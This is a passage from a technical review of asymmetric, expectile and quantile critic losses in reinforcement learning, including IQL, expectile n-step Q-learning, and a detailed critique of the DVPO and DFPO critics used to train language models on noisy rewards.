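
A simplified loss illustrates the effect. Take squared error and add a one-sided term with weight $w$:

$$\mathbb E\big[(G-v)^2 + w\max(0, G-v)\big].$$

As $v$ rises, the expected loss changes at the rate $2(v - \mathbb E[G]) - w\,P(G>v)$. Setting this to zero gives

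$$v = \mathbb E[G] + \frac{w}{2}\,P(G>v).$$

The minimiser $v$ is the mean plus $w/2$ times the probability that the target exceeds the prediction. With 0/1 rewards and success rate $p$, that probability is $p$ for any prediction in $[0, 1)$, so $v = (1 + w/2)p$. At $w = 0.2$ this is $1.1p$, so a success rate of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.55, and 0.8 gives 0.88. Above a success rate of about 0.91, the prediction is 1.

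If the targets have no noise, the critic can match them exactly and the shift is zero. If they are noisy, the loss penalizes even a correct critic. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is below the target on every success, so the loss penalizes it as an underestimate. The loss therefore makes the critic more optimistic whether or not it was underestimating.

DVPO combines this penalty with seven other terms and predicts quantiles, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of its actual bias. The same mechanism can still bias DVPO, because its target mean averages the quantiles for one sampled response, which does not remove the randomness of that response's reward.

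Averaging rewards over many responses would reduce the shift, but slowly. If each target were the mean reward of 100 responses to the same prompt, the shift at $p = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$ would fall from 0.05 to about 0.03.

The added optimism exactly corrects the prediction when a grader rejects a fraction $\rho_-$ of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones. The average reward is then $(1-\rho_-)p$, and a weight of $w = 2\rho_-/(1-\rho_-)$ restores the prediction to $p$. For the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers, this weight is 0.23. The same weight would increase the error with the language model grader that accepted a third of wrong answers. At a true success rate of 0.2, that grader's average reward is already 0.44, and the penalty would raise the prediction to 0.49.

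Squaring the one-sided term turns the loss into an expectile loss with $\tau = (1+w)/(2+w)$, or about 0.55 at $w = 0.2$. The unsquared version can shift the prediction by at most $w/2$. If rewards were 0 or 10 with equal probability, the squared version would raise the prediction from 5 to 5.45, and the unsquared version only to 5.05. A designer who rescales the rewards must therefore also rescale the unsquared penalty's weight.

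### Unequal learning rates

The idea is older than these losses. A system that stores its estimates in a table usually moves each one by a learning rate times the surprise, which is the target minus the estimate. The system can instead use a rate $\alpha$ when the target is above the estimate and $\beta$ when it is below. With small steps, the estimate then settles around the point where, over many updates, $\alpha$ times the total size of the positive surprises equals $\beta$ times the total size of the negative ones. That point is the expectile with $\tau = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

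*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* generalises this by applying a utility function to each one-step surprise. The paper notes that this transforms the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. In the table above, for example, a critic with $\tau = 0.7$ values a 20% chance of success as if it were a 37% chance. With suitable utility functions, the resulting behaviour has features that prospect theory (a psychological account of choice under risk) attributes to people, such as different attitudes to gains and losses.

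Designers of robot teams had a different reason for using unequal learning rates. When each robot learns separately and cannot see what its partners do, a good action can earn a very low reward because a partner did something else. Suppose action A earns 10 if the partner also chooses A and −30 if not, while action C always earns 5. If the partner is still exploring and chooses A half the time, A averages −10, so an ordinary learner chooses C and the team never finds its best joint action.

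*Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat) reduces the weight of such penalties. With the paper's rates of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the estimate for A in this example settles near 6.4, above C's 5. An earlier method, Distributed Q-Learning, makes no update when an outcome is worse than expected ($\beta = 0$), so each estimate rises towards the best outcome ever seen.

They tested both methods on two-player games with three actions per player. The Climbing game has one best joint action and a severe penalty for some mismatches. The Penalty game has two joint actions tied for best, and if one player follows the first while the other follows the second, they receive a penalty of 100. The table gives the percentage of 3,000 trials that ended on a best joint action.

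| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1 | 64.0 |
| Distributed Q-Learning | 95.8 | 50.6 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5 | 99.8 |

Distributed Q-Learning failed in the Penalty game because players who ignore penalties rate both good actions equally and then choose matching actions only half the time. A small response to outcomes worse than expected was enough to break the tie.

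Hysteretic learning works when bad outcomes come from partners who will later improve. If they come from chance, the same weighting overvalues gambles. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe hysteretic learners as vulnerable to misleading random rewards. Lenient learning addresses this by ignoring most bad outcomes early on and fewer as experience accumulates. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) warns that, with neural networks, optimistic updates can worsen Q-learning's existing overestimation. In its experiments, hysteretic updates did not improve on the underlying methods.

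### Implicit Q-Learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method, lowers the value estimates of actions that are missing from the data. In the best-known use of the expectile, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use it to avoid evaluating such actions at all.

The starting target is $r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action recorded in the data. Minimizing squared error on this target gives the value of the policy that collected the data, and that policy may be poor. An upper expectile gives more weight to the higher targets, which belong to the better recorded actions, and so approximates the value of choosing the best of them.

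The problem is that a target can also be high because the environment happened to move to a good state. Kostrikov and colleagues call this a "lucky" sample. Their solution, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), uses two networks with different losses:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell_\tau\big(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)\big)\big], \qquad \mathbb E\big[\big(r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Here $\ell_\tau$ is the expectile loss. The $\hat Q$ network is trained with squared error, so it averages over random outcomes. The $\hat V$ network is fit to these averages, so the asymmetry applies only to differences between actions.

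Suppose action A earns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, action B always earns 0.3, and the data contain both equally often. Training $\hat Q$ directly with a 0.7 expectile loss gives A 0.37 and B 0.3, so the system prefers the worse action. In IQL, $\hat Q$ is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and the 0.7 expectile of those two numbers is 0.27. As $\tau$ approaches 1, this expectile approaches 0.3, the value of the better action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that with exact learning, $V$ never exceeds the value of the best action in the data and converges to it in this limit.

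In practice, a $\tau$ very close to 1 makes training harder. The IQL experiments used 0.7 on simulated movement tasks and 0.9 on Ant Maze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and few if any recorded routes are close to optimal. Over six Ant Maze datasets, IQL's scores totalled 378.0 and CQL's 303.6, and no other method exceeded 164. Over nine movement datasets, which contain more good behaviour, IQL's scores totalled 692.4 and CQL's 698.5.

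The method was tested in a small maze where one move in four sent the system to a random state. Of the 100 recorded routes, 99 consisted of random actions. With $\tau = 0.95$, the learned values still closely matched the optimal ones.

Errors in IQL's critic can still have the same effect as real differences between actions. If two actions are equally good but one estimate is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the 0.7 expectile is 0.04 too high. To limit this bias, Kostrikov and colleagues fit $\hat V$ to the lower of two critics' estimates.

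### Luck and skill

IQL's second network is unnecessary if outcomes are deterministic, and some designers leave it out. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) applies the expectile loss directly to $\hat Q$ in TD3 and SAC, and warns that this can make the system risk-seeking in a random environment. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) gives the same reason for adding $\hat V$ when transitions are random.

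*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) drops $\hat Q$ instead and fits $\hat V$ to an upper expectile of $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is too optimistic in stochastic environments but reports that the method performs well in practice. Its performance may be due more to the usual test environments, many of which are nearly deterministic, than to the loss.

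In text generation the next state is deterministic, but the return can still vary because the policy may write a better or worse continuation or the grader may make a random error. An upper expectile responds to both. If the variation comes from the continuations, an upper expectile is a reasonable estimate of the return a better policy could achieve.

If the variation in returns comes from the grader, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model never solves a prompt and the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. The average reward is 0.1, but the expectile of the returns at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.5. IQL would avoid this in principle because it fits the expectile to $Q$ instead of the returns. Every complete answer has a true $Q$ of 0.1, so a $\hat V$ fitted to accurate values of $Q$ is also 0.1 at any $\tau$.

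Averaging does not remove a systematic error. If the grader accepts every answer that contains "Certainly", those answers have a $Q$ of 1, and an upper expectile raises the estimated value of any state from which the policy sometimes writes the word. This value is a reasonable estimate of the reward a better-trained policy could collect, but not of how often that policy would be correct.

### Upper expectiles of multi-step targets

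In IQL the asymmetry works best on $\hat V$, but two 2026 papers put it on $\hat Q$ for a good reason. Both use $n$-step targets, which add up $n$ recorded rewards before bootstrapping:

$$G = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_{t+n}, a).$$

This way, a distant reward affects the value estimates for earlier steps sooner. But the target for the action at step $t$ now depends on the recorded actions that followed it, which may come from an older and worse policy. If they do, the estimate is too low even if the action at step $t$ was excellent.

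Suppose that after a certain action, half of the recorded continuations earned 1 and half earned 0.2. A critic trained with squared error estimates the action's value as 0.6, and one trained with a 0.8 expectile estimates it as 0.84. The training data are the same whether the difference in returns was due to the later actions or to chance. If it was due to the later actions, a good policy could always earn 1, and the expectile reduces the underestimate from 0.4 to 0.16. If it was due to chance, the true value is 0.6 and the expectile is 0.24 too high.

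Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) encounter this problem in *Endpoint Replay* while trying to shrink a system's memory of past experience. They store one 10-step summary in place of ten separate steps and train on the summaries with an expectile loss. On 12 Atari games with ten random seeds each, the expectile loss outperformed squared error in 79 of 120 paired runs when the memory was ten times smaller than usual, and in 93 of 120 when it was fifty times smaller.

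Panahi and colleagues prove that repeated policy improvement with their method reaches the optimal policy, but only if the environment is deterministic. They consider the method unsuitable for very random environments and suggest lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 during training to limit the bias.

They also prove that for $\tau$ above 0.5, splitting a long target into shorter bootstrapped ones can only raise the values. Suppose two consecutive steps each independently earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected total is 1. At $\tau = 0.7$, one-step targets apply the expectile at each step and give $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. A two-step target applies it once to the sum, where good and bad luck partly cancel, and gives 1.25.

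Ghanem and Ghogho's method, Expectile n-step Q-learning (ENQ), uses $\tau = 0.8$ and $n = 4$. In a deterministic environment, an exact version never exceeds the optimal values. In a random one, they bound the bias of a single update that starts from the optimal values:

$$-\mu \;\le\; \text{bias} \;\le\; -\mu + \frac{2\tau-1}{2(1-\tau)}\,\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average loss from the recorded later actions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target. The coefficient of $\sigma$ is 1.5 at $\tau = 0.8$, 9 at 0.95 and 49 at 0.99, so the possible optimism grows quickly as $\tau$ approaches 1.

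On 20 robot tasks from the OGBench collection, with one of two policy types, ENQ averaged 69.0% success. Ordinary $n$-step learning averaged 28.5%, and Long-Horizon Q-learning (LQL), which adds squared one-sided penalties to one-step learning, averaged 59.0%. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper with partly different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

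Ghanem and Ghogho ran a more informative comparison, sweeping over $\tau$ in one codebase. They also varied the horizon and the type of policy on two tasks, with four seeds each. On a block-stacking task with $n = 4$, success rose from 0.0% with the symmetric loss to 64.5% with an upper expectile. On a maze task with $n = 16$, it rose from 7.8% to 53.8%. An upper expectile had the highest average in 10 of 12 configurations, but this is weak evidence by itself because three of the four values of $\tau$ were above 0.5. If $\tau$ made no difference, an upper expectile would still have the highest average in about nine configurations. The extreme setting of 0.99 did poorly on the maze task.

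They then tested where to apply the asymmetric loss. The alternative to ENQ, modelled on IQL, fitted a separate $\hat V$ to an upper expectile of the $n$-step targets and trained $\hat Q$ on the same targets with squared error. ENQ did substantially better on both tasks, probably because the target for $\hat Q$ includes the poor later actions, and squared error averages over them. An upper expectile on $\hat V$ raises only the bootstrapped value at the end of the target.

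This result does not count against IQL, because IQL fits $\hat V$ to the averages that $\hat Q$ has learned, whereas this baseline fitted it directly to individual targets, which include luck. The baseline also used ENQ's settings and was not tuned separately. Together, the two papers suggest that the asymmetric loss should be applied to the network whose targets vary because of choices the policy can improve.

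The last test made the block-stacking environment random by adding noise to every action. At the strongest noise level, ENQ with $\tau = 0.8$ succeeded 59.0% of the time, ordinary $n$-step learning 48.4% and LQL 5.4%. The best result, 89.3%, came from $\tau = 0.95$ with a conservative target that subtracted half the standard deviation of ten critics' estimates. The same subtraction reduced success at lower values of $\tau$. An upper expectile and a lower bound can therefore complement each other, although the evidence is four seeds on one task.

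### Expectiles as the policy's goal

In all these methods, the goal is a high average return, and the asymmetry is used to help the critic. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) makes the expectile itself the goal. It uses costs rather than rewards, so an expectile level above 0.5 puts more weight on bad outcomes and makes the policy risk-averse.

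One of their examples compares an action whose cost averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and a steadier one whose cost averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a single choice, the steadier action has the lower expectile once the level exceeds about 0.70. With two choices in a row and $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold rises to about 0.77, because the extra average cost adds up in full while independent random variations partly cancel.

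Patel and colleagues derive a policy gradient for this objective. On simulated movement tasks, it gave higher average rewards and lower variance than both REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and two other risk-averse objectives. With 0/1 rewards on a single prompt, such an objective would not change which policy is best, because the expectile rises whenever the success rate does.

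## Shaping the two tails separately: the DVPO critic and its tests

Unlike a critic with a single output, a quantile critic lets designers treat the best and worst predicted outcomes differently. Zhu and colleagues do this in DVPO, their variant of PPO for noisy rewards. They want a narrow lower tail, so that undeserved low rewards have less influence, and a wide upper tail, so that the policy keeps exploring responses that might do well.

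DVPO scored higher on average than PPO and several other methods in its designers' tests. But its policy update uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, so it is not obvious how the shape of the tails could help.

### Targets made of quantiles

The DVPO critic has three heads, which are small output networks on top of one shared language model. At each token, every head predicts 200 quantiles of the return, and the critic averages the three predictions for each quantile. DVPO then applies GAE to each quantile separately. For quantile $j$,

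$$A_{t,j} = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1,j} - V_{t,j} + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1,j}, \qquad \text{target}_{t,j} = V_{t,j} + A_{t,j}.$$

$\lambda$ determines how much the quantiles of one target differ. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, a critic has only three quantiles, and a response is two tokens from its end. After the next token, the critic predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the finished response earns a reward of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Low target | Middle target | High target |
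|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ every target quantile equals the observed return, so the target has no spread. One token before the end, all three targets are 1 for every $\lambda$.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes GAE as a weighted average of estimates that span different numbers of steps. With $D$ tokens left, the actual return has weight $\lambda^{D-1}$, and the remaining weight falls on estimates that use the critic's later predictions. All the spread within a DVPO target therefore comes from the critic.

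Zhu and colleagues do not report $\lambda$. DVPO's equations use one $\lambda$ for both the critic's target and the advantage. Many recent systems use a separate $\lambda$ for the target, which Wei and colleagues note is typically set to 1. If DVPO used the common value of 0.95 for both, the target at a token 100 steps from the end would consist almost entirely of the critic's own predictions.

Plain quantile regression works even when each target has no spread, because returns differ between responses. Loss terms that compare the predicted tail with a single target's tail cause the difficulty.

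### The eight loss terms

The critic minimises a weighted sum of eight terms. The two tails are the lowest and highest 20 of the 200 quantiles, or 10% each.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Distance between each predicted and target quantile | 1 |
| Risk weighting | The same distances, with more weight on low quantiles | 0.3 |
| Lower-tail calibration | Squared difference between the lower tails of prediction and target | 0.5 |
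| Upper-tail calibration | Squared difference between the upper tails | 0.3 |
| Mean shift | A predicted mean below the target mean | 0.2 |
| Tail shape | A lower tail wider than the target's, or an upper tail narrower than the target's | 0.1 |
| Tail curvature | A lower tail that curves upwards, or an upper tail that curves downwards | 0.2 |
| Consistency | Differences between the three heads | 0.1 |

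The risk weighting does not change the ideal predictions, because multiplying a quantile's loss by a positive number leaves its minimum in the same place. In a network of limited capacity, though, the weighting may improve the fit of the low quantiles and worsen the fit of the high ones.

Tail calibration can change the ideal predictions. Let $m_L$ and $m_U$ be the means of the predicted lower and upper tails, and let primes mark the target. With 20 quantiles in each tail, the two printed terms equal

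$$0.5 \cdot 20\,(m'_L - m_L)^2 + 0.3 \cdot 20\,(m'_U - m_U)^2.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, $m'_L$ and $m'_U$ both equal the reward of one response. Minimizing squared error against a noisy target gives the target's average, so each term pulls its tail towards the success rate $p$. This shrinks the spread that the quantile loss is meant to capture, and with the printed weights the two terms are much stronger than the quantile loss in the tails.

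This can bias the mean. Suppose both tails sit at $p$ and the other 160 quantiles are correct. For success rates between 0.1 and 0.9, the predicted mean is then $1.2p - 0.1$. This is correct at a success rate of 0.5, but the critic predicts 0.14 when the true rate is 0.2 and 0.86 when it is 0.8, so it is conservative on hard prompts and optimistic on easy ones. The Huber smoothing in DVPO's quantile loss has the opposite effect, so the two errors may partly cancel.

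A lower $\lambda$ does not remove the problem. At the final token, every target quantile still equals the reward, so the calibration terms pull both tails towards the average reward. These narrowed tails then carry over to the targets at earlier tokens. However, the upper tail is wide in Zhu and colleagues' plot of DVPO's predictions at one token of an answer. The critic may have been far from the minimum of its loss, or the code may differ from the printed formula.

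The tail-shape term creates the intended asymmetry most directly:

$$\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}_L - \operatorname{Var}'_L\big) + \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}'_U - \operatorname{Var}_U\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_L$ and $\operatorname{Var}_U$ are the variances of the quantiles in each predicted tail. At $\lambda = 1$ both target variances are 0. The lower half of the term then penalises any spread in the lower tail, while the upper half is always zero. The term would contract the lower tail as intended but do nothing to widen the upper one.

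For $\lambda$ below 1, the upper half can have an effect, but only by copying spread from the predictions at later tokens, which have a total weight of $1 - \lambda^{D-1}$ in the target. If the predicted upper tail is equally wide at every token, the target's upper tail is narrower than the predicted one and the penalty is zero. The penalty is positive only where the critic predicts a wider upper tail later in the response than at the current token.

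The curvature term uses the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. The printed formula applies both of its penalties to the lower tail, but the pseudocode applies one to each tail, which matches the stated purpose. Because the term averages the changes from one gap to the next, the intermediate gaps cancel and the result depends only on the first and last gaps. The term penalises a lower tail whose gaps grow from the bottom up and an upper tail whose gaps shrink towards the top.

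Neither penalty applies to a normal distribution, because its quantiles are furthest apart at both extremes. Zhu and colleagues describe the lower-tail curvature as risk-averse and the upper-tail curvature as optimistic, but the two conditions are mirror images, so together they favour neither direction.

DVPO's consistency term reduces disagreement among its three heads, whereas several conservative methods treat disagreement between critics as a sign of uncertainty and subtract it from the target. The mean-shift penalty makes the critic more optimistic wherever its targets are noisy, as the derivation in the previous section showed.

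### What reaches the policy

DVPO averages the 200 advantages at each token and gives the policy that average. Averaging the GAE equation over $j$ gives

$$\bar A_t = r_t + \gamma \bar V_{t+1} - \bar V_t + \gamma\lambda \bar A_{t+1},$$

where a bar marks a mean over quantiles. This is ordinary GAE for a critic that predicts $\bar V$. Two critics with the same mean at every token therefore give the policy identical advantages, however different their tails are. A state where every quantile is 0.6 and one where 40% of the quantiles are 0 and 60% are 1 have the same effect.

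DVPO never uses high estimates to choose what to try, so the wide upper tail is not an exploration bonus. The tail terms can affect the policy by moving the mean. They can also affect it indirectly, because all 600 outputs share one language model and training any of them changes the features the others use.

Evidence from another critic makes the indirect effect plausible. The categorical critic in *Start Classifying* also passes only a mean to an unchanged policy update, yet it improved results outside mathematics as well. On seven question-answering tests with a search tool, it raised average accuracy to 47.13%, from 44.91% with squared error. With many outputs, the correction from each example can combine many directions in the last layer instead of following a single fixed one. However, the earlier tests of this critic's targets showed that more outputs are not enough by themselves.

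Zhu and colleagues illustrate the critics by colouring each word of a response according to its advantage. On a physics question, DVPO gave distinctive advantages to words such as "nucleus" and "quarks", while PPO's advantages varied little. The pictures do not establish that DVPO's advantages were more accurate, because a word can be important to the subject without having changed the chance of success. Zhu and colleagues did not check the critic's mean against sampled continuations, as *Start Classifying* did. That comparison would show whether DVPO's tail terms make the mean more accurate.

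### Tests with noisy labels and a reward model

For the mathematics and science experiments, Zhu and colleagues created noisy labels by majority vote. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, answered each training question five times, and its most common answer became the label. When that label is wrong, training rewards a common mistake and gives no reward for the correct answer.

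They started with 39,000 mathematics problems and kept the 31,209 on which at least three answers agreed. For science, they started with 26,529 questions from the SuperGPQA collection and kept the 10,075 on which at least two answers agreed. Requiring only two is a weak standard, because two of the other three could agree on a different answer.

The dialogue experiment scored replies with a reward model, trained on 36,000 labelled examples, instead of with labels. The system was an assistant that answers phone calls for a user, and the data came from Honor-Dialogue. The policy trained on 50,952 conversations that excluded four subject areas, so that the researchers could test it on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o then graded the dialogues against a fixed rubric that measured whether the assistant completed the task, whether it dealt with the details of the request, and how good the conversation was.

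In a check of the conversation-quality scores, GPT-4o averaged 4.505 out of 5 over 1,110 dialogues and four human annotators averaged 4.526. The annotators' own averages ranged from 4.330 to 4.689. The similar overall averages do not show that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed about individual dialogues.

The comparison included PPO and three methods without a critic: GRPO, Dr. GRPO (which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards) and Reinforce++. It also included a version of PPO, labelled "Robust Bellman", that uses the lowest of several value estimates as the critic's target. The table gives average scores in per cent. The first two columns are averages over the same seven mathematics and science tests, and the last is an average over five dialogue areas after 500 training steps.

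| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics | Trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.64 | 34.64 | 86.26 |
| GRPO | 35.77 | 35.28 | 28.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | 36.25 | 36.75 | 56.39 |
| Reinforce++ | 37.72 | 36.65 | 83.85 |
| PPO | 37.34 | 34.72 | 85.20 |
| PPO with worst-case targets | 36.23 | 35.98 | No result |
| DVPO | 39.63 | 39.70 | 86.79 |

DVPO had the highest average in every column. It also came first on a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model, scoring 34.47 after science training compared with 32.45 for PPO. The worst-case critic has no dialogue result because its policy stopped following the required response format.

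On dialogue, DVPO improved the model by about half a point, while the other methods made it worse. Averaged over the five areas, DVPO raised task completion from 71.48% to 73.66% but lowered the conversation-quality score from 92.76% to 91.98%. In healthcare, DVPO scored 87.67%, below both the untrained model (90.23%) and PPO (90.87%).

Most of the gain from science training appeared on mathematics. DVPO raised the average of the four mathematics tests from 58.40% to 66.48% but the average of the three science tests only from 2.96% to 3.83%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation. Part of the gain may have little to do with the subject, since a model could also score higher by learning to finish its answer within the 4,096-token limit.

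The science scores are hard to interpret. One of the tests, GPQA, normally has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, but every method scored between 2% and 6%. The models may have answered without seeing the options, or the grader may have rejected the format of their answers.

AIME24 has only 30 problems, but it strongly affects the averages because all seven tests count equally. It accounts for 31% of DVPO's lead over PPO after science training, 57% after mathematics training and 70% on the smaller model. The published AIME24 scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each model answered every problem twice. One more correct answer out of 60 would raise the seven-test average by 0.24 points.

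Zhu and colleagues report no seeds or error bars for these results. The comparison with GRPO may also depend on the batch size. When Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO matched or beat it once batches reached 256 or 1,024 responses, depending on how much PPO bootstrapped.

### The contribution of each loss term

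The ablation adds the loss terms one after another, always with science training. PPO is included here for comparison.

| Critic loss | Science tests | Mathematics tests | AIME24 | All seven tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.76 | 63.27 | 51.67 | 37.34 | |
| Quantile regression | 3.65 | 61.37 | 45.00 | 36.63 | |
| Plus consistency | 3.73 | 63.73 | 51.67 | 38.02 | +1.39 |
| Plus tail calibration | 3.74 | 64.42 | 51.67 | 38.42 | +0.40 |
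| Plus mean shift | 3.29 | 65.17 | 51.67 | 38.65 | +0.23 |
| Plus tail shape and curvature | 3.83 | 66.48 | 56.67 | 39.63 | +0.98 |

Quantile regression alone scored 0.71 points below PPO, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The largest single gain came from making the three heads agree (consistency), which does not involve the tails or the direction of errors. The tail terms in the table together added 1.38 points, about the same as consistency. The table has no separate row for the risk weighting.

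Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tail terms matter most, but tail calibration itself raised mathematics accuracy only from 63.73% to 64.42%. They credit it with the full rise from 61.37%, which includes the effect of the consistency step.

The mean-shift penalty had a very small effect. The overall average rose by 0.23 points, slightly less than one correct AIME24 answer adds to it. Accuracy rose by 1.80 points on MATH500, which is nine of its 500 problems, and fell by 1.45 points on GPQA, which is about eight questions at roughly 0.18 points each. The penalty may have helped on mathematics and hurt on science, but changes this small could easily come from chance.

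The evidence for the tail shape and curvature terms is stronger, since adding them gains nearly one point and raises accuracy in both subjects. But 73% of that gain comes from AIME24, apparently from three more correct answers out of 60. The ablation adds both terms at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the asymmetric shape term from that of the symmetric curvature term.

Another experiment varied the size of the tails. The average was 36.44 with no tails, 36.97 with tails of 5%, 39.63 with 10% and 37.41 with 20%. Removing the tails from the full method therefore lowered the average by 3.19 points, more than twice their effect in the ablation. This is the best evidence for the tail terms, but hard to reconcile with the ablation. A tail size of 0 should leave quantile regression, the risk weighting, consistency and the mean-shift penalty, yet quantile regression and consistency alone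 had scored 38.02, 1.58 points more than the run with no tails.

One explanation is that the mean-shift penalty or the risk weighting hurts performance unless the tail terms are present. A cumulative ablation can't rule this out because it tests each term only together with the terms added before it. Another explanation is that scores vary by a point or more from run to run, in which case most rows of the ablation are too close to tell apart.

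The average also depended on the number of quantiles. It rose from 37.02 with 50 quantiles to 38.38 with 100 and 39.63 with 200, then fell to 37.64 with 500. Zhu and colleagues suggest that very fine quantiles fit noise. A simpler explanation may be that the calibration terms, as printed, get stronger in proportion to the number of quantiles in each tail. Going from 50 quantiles to 500 makes them ten times stronger unless the designer lowers their weights.

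Both searches used the same seven tests as the main comparison, and the headline score comes from the best setting, so it is subject to the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings may differ between tasks and require tuning.

### A later critic without the mean-shift penalty

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed quantiles with a flow, a network that turns random numbers into samples from a distribution. The critic draws 50 numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the network moves each one towards a possible return for the current text. The sorted results serve as quantiles. DFPO then applies GAE to each quantile and gives the policy the mean advantage, as DVPO does, so the tails again have no direct influence.

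DFPO trains the flow by pairing a random starting number $x_0$ with a target return $x_1$ and teaching the network to predict the displacement $x_1 - x_0$. At prediction time, the researchers favour moving from start to end in a single step. Under the main loss alone, that step takes every starting number to the mean target. This is because $x_0$ contains no information about which target it will be paired with, so the best predicted displacement is the mean target minus $x_0$.

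Any spread must therefore come from imperfect training or from the other loss terms. Zhu and colleagues describe the one-step prediction as an approximation of the overall average and argue that it filters out noise.

DFPO keeps a curvature term and a term that matches both tails to the target, now with equal weights, but it has no mean-shift penalty. Its ablation uses the same model, science training data and seven tests as DVPO's, and starts from the same quantile-regression result.

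| Critic loss | All seven tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 36.63 | |
| Plus flow training | 38.32 | +1.69 |
| Plus tail matching | 38.35 | +0.03 |
| Plus tail curvature | 38.82 | +0.47 |
| Plus extra weight on sensitive states | 38.94 | +0.12 |
| Plus flow consistency | 39.90 | +0.96 |
| Plus a limit on sharp changes in the output | 40.25 | +0.35 |

The tail terms added half a point in total. The gain from curvature came entirely from AMC23, a small competition test on which accuracy rose by 5.00 points, while accuracy stayed the same or fell on each of the other six. The flow and its consistency terms, one of which pulls predictions towards the critic's current mean, added much more.

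As with DVPO, removing the tails from the finished method had a larger effect than the ablation suggests. The average fell from 40.25 to 37.68 with a tail size of 0, and to 37.21 with tails of 20%. The tail terms may work better with the later additions. The researchers again chose the best tail size on the same tests.

DFPO does not report a direct comparison with DVPO, but the shared set-up allows a rough one. DFPO scored higher after science training, by 40.25 to 39.63. DVPO scored higher after mathematics training, by 39.70 to 39.34, and on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, by 34.47 to 33.75. DFPO, the later method, therefore did about as well without a mean-shift penalty. The penalty does not seem necessary for results at this level, although the two critics differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

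The DFPO experiments, unlike the DVPO ones, include repeated runs. Four seeds gave averages of 39.74, 39.75, 40.25 and 40.09 after science training. The headline figure is the best of the four. Their mean is 39.96 and their standard deviation is about 0.25, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.36. If DVPO varies by the same amount, the 0.23-point gain from its mean-shift penalty could easily be due to chance, while the 0.98-point gain from shape and curvature probably is not.

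The baseline scores appear to be less consistent between the two papers. After mathematics training, the DVPO tables list Reinforce++ at 36.65 and Dr. GRPO at 36.75, but the later DFPO tables list them at 38.10 and 38.23. With the later figures, DVPO's lead over Dr. GRPO, the stronger of the two, shrinks from 2.95 points to 1.47.

In the later tables, PPO scored 88.8% on dialogue at step 250, higher than DVPO's 86.79% at step 500, but then fell to 85.2% at step 500 and 61.5% at step 1,000. DFPO stayed between 86.5% and 87.3% throughout, which is good evidence that its training was more stable. But a designer who could detect PPO's decline early and stop at step 250 would have had the best dialogue model in either set of results.

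The comparison with worst-case targets is weak evidence against conservatism in general. DVPO describes this baseline as taking the lowest estimate from several heads, while DFPO, by Zhu and colleagues, describes it as taking the lowest of 200 predicted values, yet both papers report identical scores for it. If the 200 values are accurate quantiles of a 0/1 reward, the lowest is 0 for any prompt that the policy fails more than about 0.5% of the time. Such a target is far more conservative than the minimum of two critics.

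This critic may also have been unstable. On one example response, its advantages ranged from −5.312 to 19.125, although a raw advantage at $\lambda = 1$ cannot exceed 1 in absolute value when rewards are 0 or 1 and predictions are between 0 and 1. Neither set of experiments tests a milder correction, such as subtracting a fraction of the standard deviation across heads, so the results do not show that DVPO's asymmetric tails are better than moderate conservatism.

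### Evidence from other groups

There appears to be no independent replication of DVPO. DFPO comes from largely the same researchers and reuses many of the earlier baseline figures. *Start Classifying* does not penalise the tails separately or train with deliberately wrong labels. It cites DisPPO (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another quantile critic for language models, as a method that models the full return distribution, but does not include it in its experiments.

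## What a biased critic does to policy updates and exploration

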